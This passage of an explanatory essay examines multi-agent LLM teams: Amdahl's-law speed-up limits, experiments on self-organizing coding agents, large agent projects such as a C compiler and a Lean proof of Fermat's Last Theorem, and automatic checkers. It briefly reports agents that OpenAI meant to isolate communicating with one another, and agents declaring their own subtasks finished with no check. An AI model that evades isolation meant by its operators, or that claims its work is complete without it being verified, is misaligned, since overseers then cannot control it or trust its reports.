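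2. *Run a known good algorithm under the same conditions.* Replace each agent with a short script that proposes a format through the same server, add the same delays, and stop a few scripts halfway.
3. *Compare the agents with it.* If the scripts agree within seconds, the conditions allow agreement, and the trouble lies in what the agents do.
4. *Lift one assumption at a time.* Deliver every message at once, for example, or give one agent everything the seven know. If the failure disappears, that assumption probably had a part in it. Changing two things together would leave the cause unclear.
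5. *Repeat with a stronger model*, and keep everything else the same.

If a simple protocol or a better model closes a gap under the same conditions, the gap was not the theoretical limit, because a true limit would have applied to them too. A stronger model that asks the user to pick the format has changed the conditions and solved an easier problem, so its success doesn't contradict a theorem about the original one.

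Failure is harder to interpret. If the scripts also fail, the operator may have picked a poor algorithm, and if every current model fails, a later one may succeed. Only a proof can establish a limit, though experiments can rule one out as the cause of a particular failure.

Anand and Pappas followed much of this procedure. They found agents failing to agree where theory allows agreement, and fixed the failure with a simple filter. In Berdoz and colleagues' version of the game, just switching to the larger of two models removed much of the failure.

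### Amdahl's law

The coding experiment by Mieczkowski and colleagues is relevant to every step. They measured how much faster a team finishes than one agent, and took their bound from Amdahl's law, published in 1967.

Suppose one agent needs an hour for a job. A share p of the work can be split freely, and the rest has to happen in sequence. With s agents, the first part takes p/s of an hour and the sequential part still takes 1 − p. The speed-up is therefore at most

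S = 1/((1 − p) + p/s).

For five agents and p = 0.9, the ceiling is 1/(0.1 + 0.18), or about 3.6. It falls to 1.7 if half the work is parallel and to 1.2 if only 20 per cent is. With seven agents and p = 0.9, it rises only to 4.4. A more capable model doesn't raise the ceiling if it speeds up all the work equally, because the single agent used for comparison gets faster too.

Mieczkowski and colleagues gave three projects to teams of one to five copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2. The projects were a mathematics library, an analysis of sales data and a program that draws images. Each consisted of twenty subtasks, and each subtask was one Python function with a written specification and tests. Ordinary code assigned the subtasks in advance in one experiment, and the agents chose their own in the other.

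| Version of the project | Subtasks in a fixed sequence | Amdahl's ceiling for five agents | Ceiling if the others work meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly parallel (90%) | 2 | 3.6 | 5 |
| Mixed (50%) | 10 | 1.7 | 2 |
| Highly serial (20%) | 16 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

The last column shows why the exact setting matters. Amdahl's law assumes that everyone else waits while one agent works through the sequence. In this experiment, the other four could do the independent subtasks in the meantime. If all subtasks take equally long, the mixed project needs only ten periods, compared with twenty for a single agent, so the maximum speedup is 2 rather than 1.7. A team that reaches Amdahl's figure may therefore still have room to improve.

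### What slowed the self-organizing teams

The median speed-up was 1.36 with assigned subtasks and 0.88 when agents chose their own. The typical self-organizing team thus took longer than one agent alone. It also failed more tests, with a median of 19 failures against 4. (These medians cover teams of all sizes and all three versions, so they are not comparable with the ceilings for five agents.)

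Amdahl's law can't explain a speed-up below 1. Its ceiling is always at least 1, because a team can let one agent do everything. The assigned teams used a known good algorithm, at least for dividing the work. A short program sorted the subtasks by their dependencies, dealt them out in turn and gave each sequence to a single agent. The same models then worked faster and broke less, so the self-organizing teams lost time because of how they divided the work.

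In one team of three, all the agents claimed the first subtask in the first round. One planned to round numbers to two decimal places and another to three. Elsewhere, agents overwrote other agents' files or started writing functions before the ones they depended on existed. The agents had names, so theorems about identical agents did not rule out their taking different subtasks.

Self-organizing teams did have one advantage, since they could pass a slow agent's remaining work to another agent instead of waiting for it to finish. The slowest agent in a round lagged behind the average by a median of 1.42 seconds in self-organizing teams, compared with 2.64 seconds in teams with fixed assignments.

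Varying the dependencies between subtasks in effect lifts an assumption. When subtasks were assigned, speed-ups generally rose as fewer subtasks had to be done in sequence, so the dependencies were limiting these teams. Self-organizing teams fell furthest behind teams with assigned subtasks on highly parallel projects, where the limit allows the largest speed-ups.

The software imposed some ordering that the work did not require. Agents could not claim a function until its predecessors were done, even though the specifications had already fixed each function's inputs and outputs. In one run, an agent reported for thirteen rounds in a row that subtask 5 was blocking it, while the code for subtasks 6 to 16 was already written and passing its tests. Letting agents finish later functions first would have raised the ceiling for every model.

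The three models come from different companies and don't form a scale from weak to strong, but comparing them is still useful. On highly parallel projects with assigned subtasks, speed-ups were on the whole significantly below Amdahl's ceiling. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone, the shortfall was not significant, so Amdahl's law doesn't explain the larger shortfalls of the other two. All three models did better with assigned subtasks than when they organized themselves. Repeating the experiment with one of the stronger models released since then would show whether the disadvantage of self-organizing remains.

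Two features of the experiment make the self-organizing teams look better. When a run exceeded the limit on rounds, Mieczkowski and colleagues repeated it up to twice and excluded it if it still failed. Only self-organizing teams needed these repeats, and 60 of the 91 were with GPT-5.2. Agents also declared their own subtasks finished, with no independent check, so some fast runs may have ended with faulty code.

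On the highly serial projects, assigned teams used an average of 5.83 times as many tokens as a single agent to achieve a speed-up of 1.13.

### A wider comparison

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team on six benchmarks, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Each team had about the same total computing budget as the single agent. In financial analysis, a team with a central coordinator succeeded 63.1 per cent of the time, compared with 34.9 per cent for one agent. In planning tasks from the game Minecraft, the success rate fell from 56.8 per cent for one agent to 17.0 per cent for a team whose members worked without contact.

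Their records suggest that this is because financial questions need several separate searches, which agents can make at the same time, whereas crafting an object in Minecraft takes one agent three short steps: look up the recipe, move the ingredients and craft. A coordinated team had one member look up the recipe, another check an inventory that everyone could already see, and a third do the crafting.

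No theorem makes that loss unavoidable, since a team could give the whole job to one member. But the fixed budget gave each member fewer steps than an agent working alone, so the experiment measured the combined effect of splitting the work and splitting the budget. Repeating it with a full budget for each member would separate the two effects.

Kim and colleagues also found that extra agents tended to hurt performance once a single agent solved more than 45 per cent of the problems. This is a statistical pattern, not a bound. In cross-validation, their model explained about 37 per cent of the variation in performance, though it correctly predicted the best kind of team for 87 per cent of held-out configurations.

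Kim and colleagues report that unchecked agents amplify errors 17.2 times and centrally coordinated ones 4.4 times, but these figures are estimates of the extra work that coordination failures cause. Teams failed tasks only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents.

Two of the six benchmarks, on repairing software and on command-line tasks, had only twenty problems per configuration, so their results are less certain. Every kind of team did worse than one agent at repairing software, by 2 to 15 per cent, while results on command-line tasks were mixed. Mieczkowski and colleagues also found that teams gain most from work with few dependencies, though their experiment was not a replication.

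### Repeating the test with newer models

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) compares several generations of its models. Teams of 10 to 80 agents had twelve hours to build an online fantasy game. In teams of 80, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes to the shared code but merged few of them. Newer models merged most of theirs, so team size alone did not make merging impossible.

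Two of the newer models, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, avoided conflicts largely by keeping to their own files, so an operator who looked only at the share of changes merged would have mistaken separate work for coordination. Only Sonnet 5 both shared files and merged most of its changes, and none of the teams produced a good game.

Anthropic also gave groups of four agents hidden profiles, tasks in which the decisive facts are spread among the members. Groups of Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, and groups of the other models only 17 to 36 per cent. Single agents with all the facts were correct close to 100 per cent of the time. Because groups of Mythos 5 did so much better, a proven limit cannot explain most of the other groups' errors.

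Another test contained a genuine limit. Three agents each had to convert the same program into a different language, and none knew at the start that the others existed. No model could satisfy all three instructions, but some models handled the conflict better than others. Agents running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 mostly locked each other out or never settled the conflict, whereas 98 per cent of runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce. In several of those runs, the agents held a speed contest between the languages, and the losers gave up their original goals.

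Anthropic concludes that coordination does not naturally emerge from greater intelligence. Its results are more mixed, since newer models did better on several measures, though not always by cooperating more.

### Large teams that succeeded

Much larger projects succeeded in 2026. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how sixteen agents spent two weeks writing a compiler that can build the Linux kernel. The agents had no leader and exchanged no direct messages. Each claimed a task by adding a file to the repository, and Git prevented two agents from holding the same task.

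Working in parallel went well while hundreds of separate tests were failing, because each agent could pick a different one. It stopped working when the only remaining test was whether the whole kernel ran. All sixteen agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's fixes. The share of the work that could be done in parallel seemed to have dropped to almost nothing.

The bugs were still spread over many files, and only the test could not be divided. Carlini therefore used GCC, an established compiler, to compile a random selection of most of the files, and used the agents' compiler for the rest. A failure now pointed to the files compiled by the agents' compiler, so each agent could look for a different bug. The agents worked in parallel again with no change of model.

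In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Dozens of agents wrote it in 11 days, proving 29,500 intermediate theorems along the way. Their first attempts had failed because they lost track of the state of the project. They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that records which statements depend on which, so agents can see what is ready to prove. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia University lab that helped build it, says that people and agents can work on its statements in parallel. A shared record fixed the problem, so the early failures weren't due to a theoretical limit either.

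Two months later, Martin (2026) reported in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* that 1,000 agents had produced a new version in 28.7 hours without Prove2Me or a researcher's direction. One agent led and 999 helped, and all of them claimed tasks and shared notes through an ordinary database. The agents used a newer model, but they also received a list of 60 statements to prove, a one-sentence sketch of the route and 47 lemmas from the earlier proof. With so many changes at once, we can't tell from the comparison which of them mattered.

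None of these teams contradicts a theorem. The work could be split into many parts, a reliable server kept track of it, and a program could check the results.

### What an automatic checker changes

Byzantine agents are hard to tolerate because other agents can't tell their false messages from true ones. A checker removes this difficulty for any claim it can test. The agents wrote the Fermat proof in Lean, a language in which a program verifies every step. Lean rejects any proof that contains an error, whichever agent wrote it. The team can then treat a rejected proof as if it had never arrived, and an agent that produces only rejected proofs as if it had crashed.

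The one-third bound on Byzantine agents then no longer matters for whether a lemma is true, and the results about late messages and stopped agents apply instead. Even if six of seven agents produced only nonsense, the seventh could still finish the proof as long as the checker and the repository kept working. An error threatens safety only if it goes undetected; otherwise it just delays the work.

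The difference is large in a long project. Suppose each of the 29,500 theorems had an independent chance of one in 10,000 of containing an unnoticed error. The chance that all of them were correct would be

0.9999²⁹⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05,

or 5 per cent. With a checker, the agents would simply have about three proofs to redo.

Checking also requires only one correct agent, whereas a majority vote among seven agents requires four. If each of the seven independently finds a correct proof with probability 0.3, at least four do so 13 per cent of the time, and at least one does so 92 per cent of the time.

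A checker can't decide between two valid options. If one agent proposes storing dates as text and another as numbers, both versions may pass every test, but the team must still settle on one. A Byzantine agent could also send one valid proposal to half the team and a different one to the rest. The limits on consensus apply to such choices, so the agents should make them through the repository, where everyone sees the same result.

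Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement correctly expresses Fermat's Last Theorem. Anthropic therefore used another program to compare the statement with the version in Lean's main mathematical library. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* also reports that the proof contains no placeholders for unproved steps and relies only on Lean's three standard axioms.

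Ordinary software rarely has such a complete check. Carlini warns that the checker must be nearly perfect, or agents will solve the wrong problem. A test suite gives the team no added protection against errors that the tests miss.

### Checking the assumptions on the running system

A theorem, or a way around one, applies to the system that is running, which may differ from the one that was designed. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another had communicated. A proof that assumed isolation would not have applied to these agents, and an operator could not have treated their answers as independent.

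Assumptions about faults can also fail unnoticed. When Martin's team ran 100 agents on one shared machine, more than half of the runs broke down because the machine ran out of memory, disk space or processing power. A protocol that tolerates three crashes among seven agents fails if one full disk stops all seven. Giving each agent its own virtual machine makes it less likely that they all fail together. Agents can also cause their own crashes. Carlini saw an agent run a command that accidentally ended the loop that kept it running.

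The operator of the seven coding agents can test most of the assumptions directly:

- Record when each message enters the queue and when it enters the recipient's context. This reveals the real delays, and any messages that the software dropped when it shortened a context.
- Stop an agent in the middle of a task and see whether the others finish.
- Try to overwrite a decision branch and confirm that the server refuses.
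- Submit code with a known error and see whether the tests catch it.
- If the argument depends on deterministic agents, send the same input several times and compare the outputs.

A new model version or a change to the surrounding software can alter any of these results, so the operator should repeat the tests after each update.
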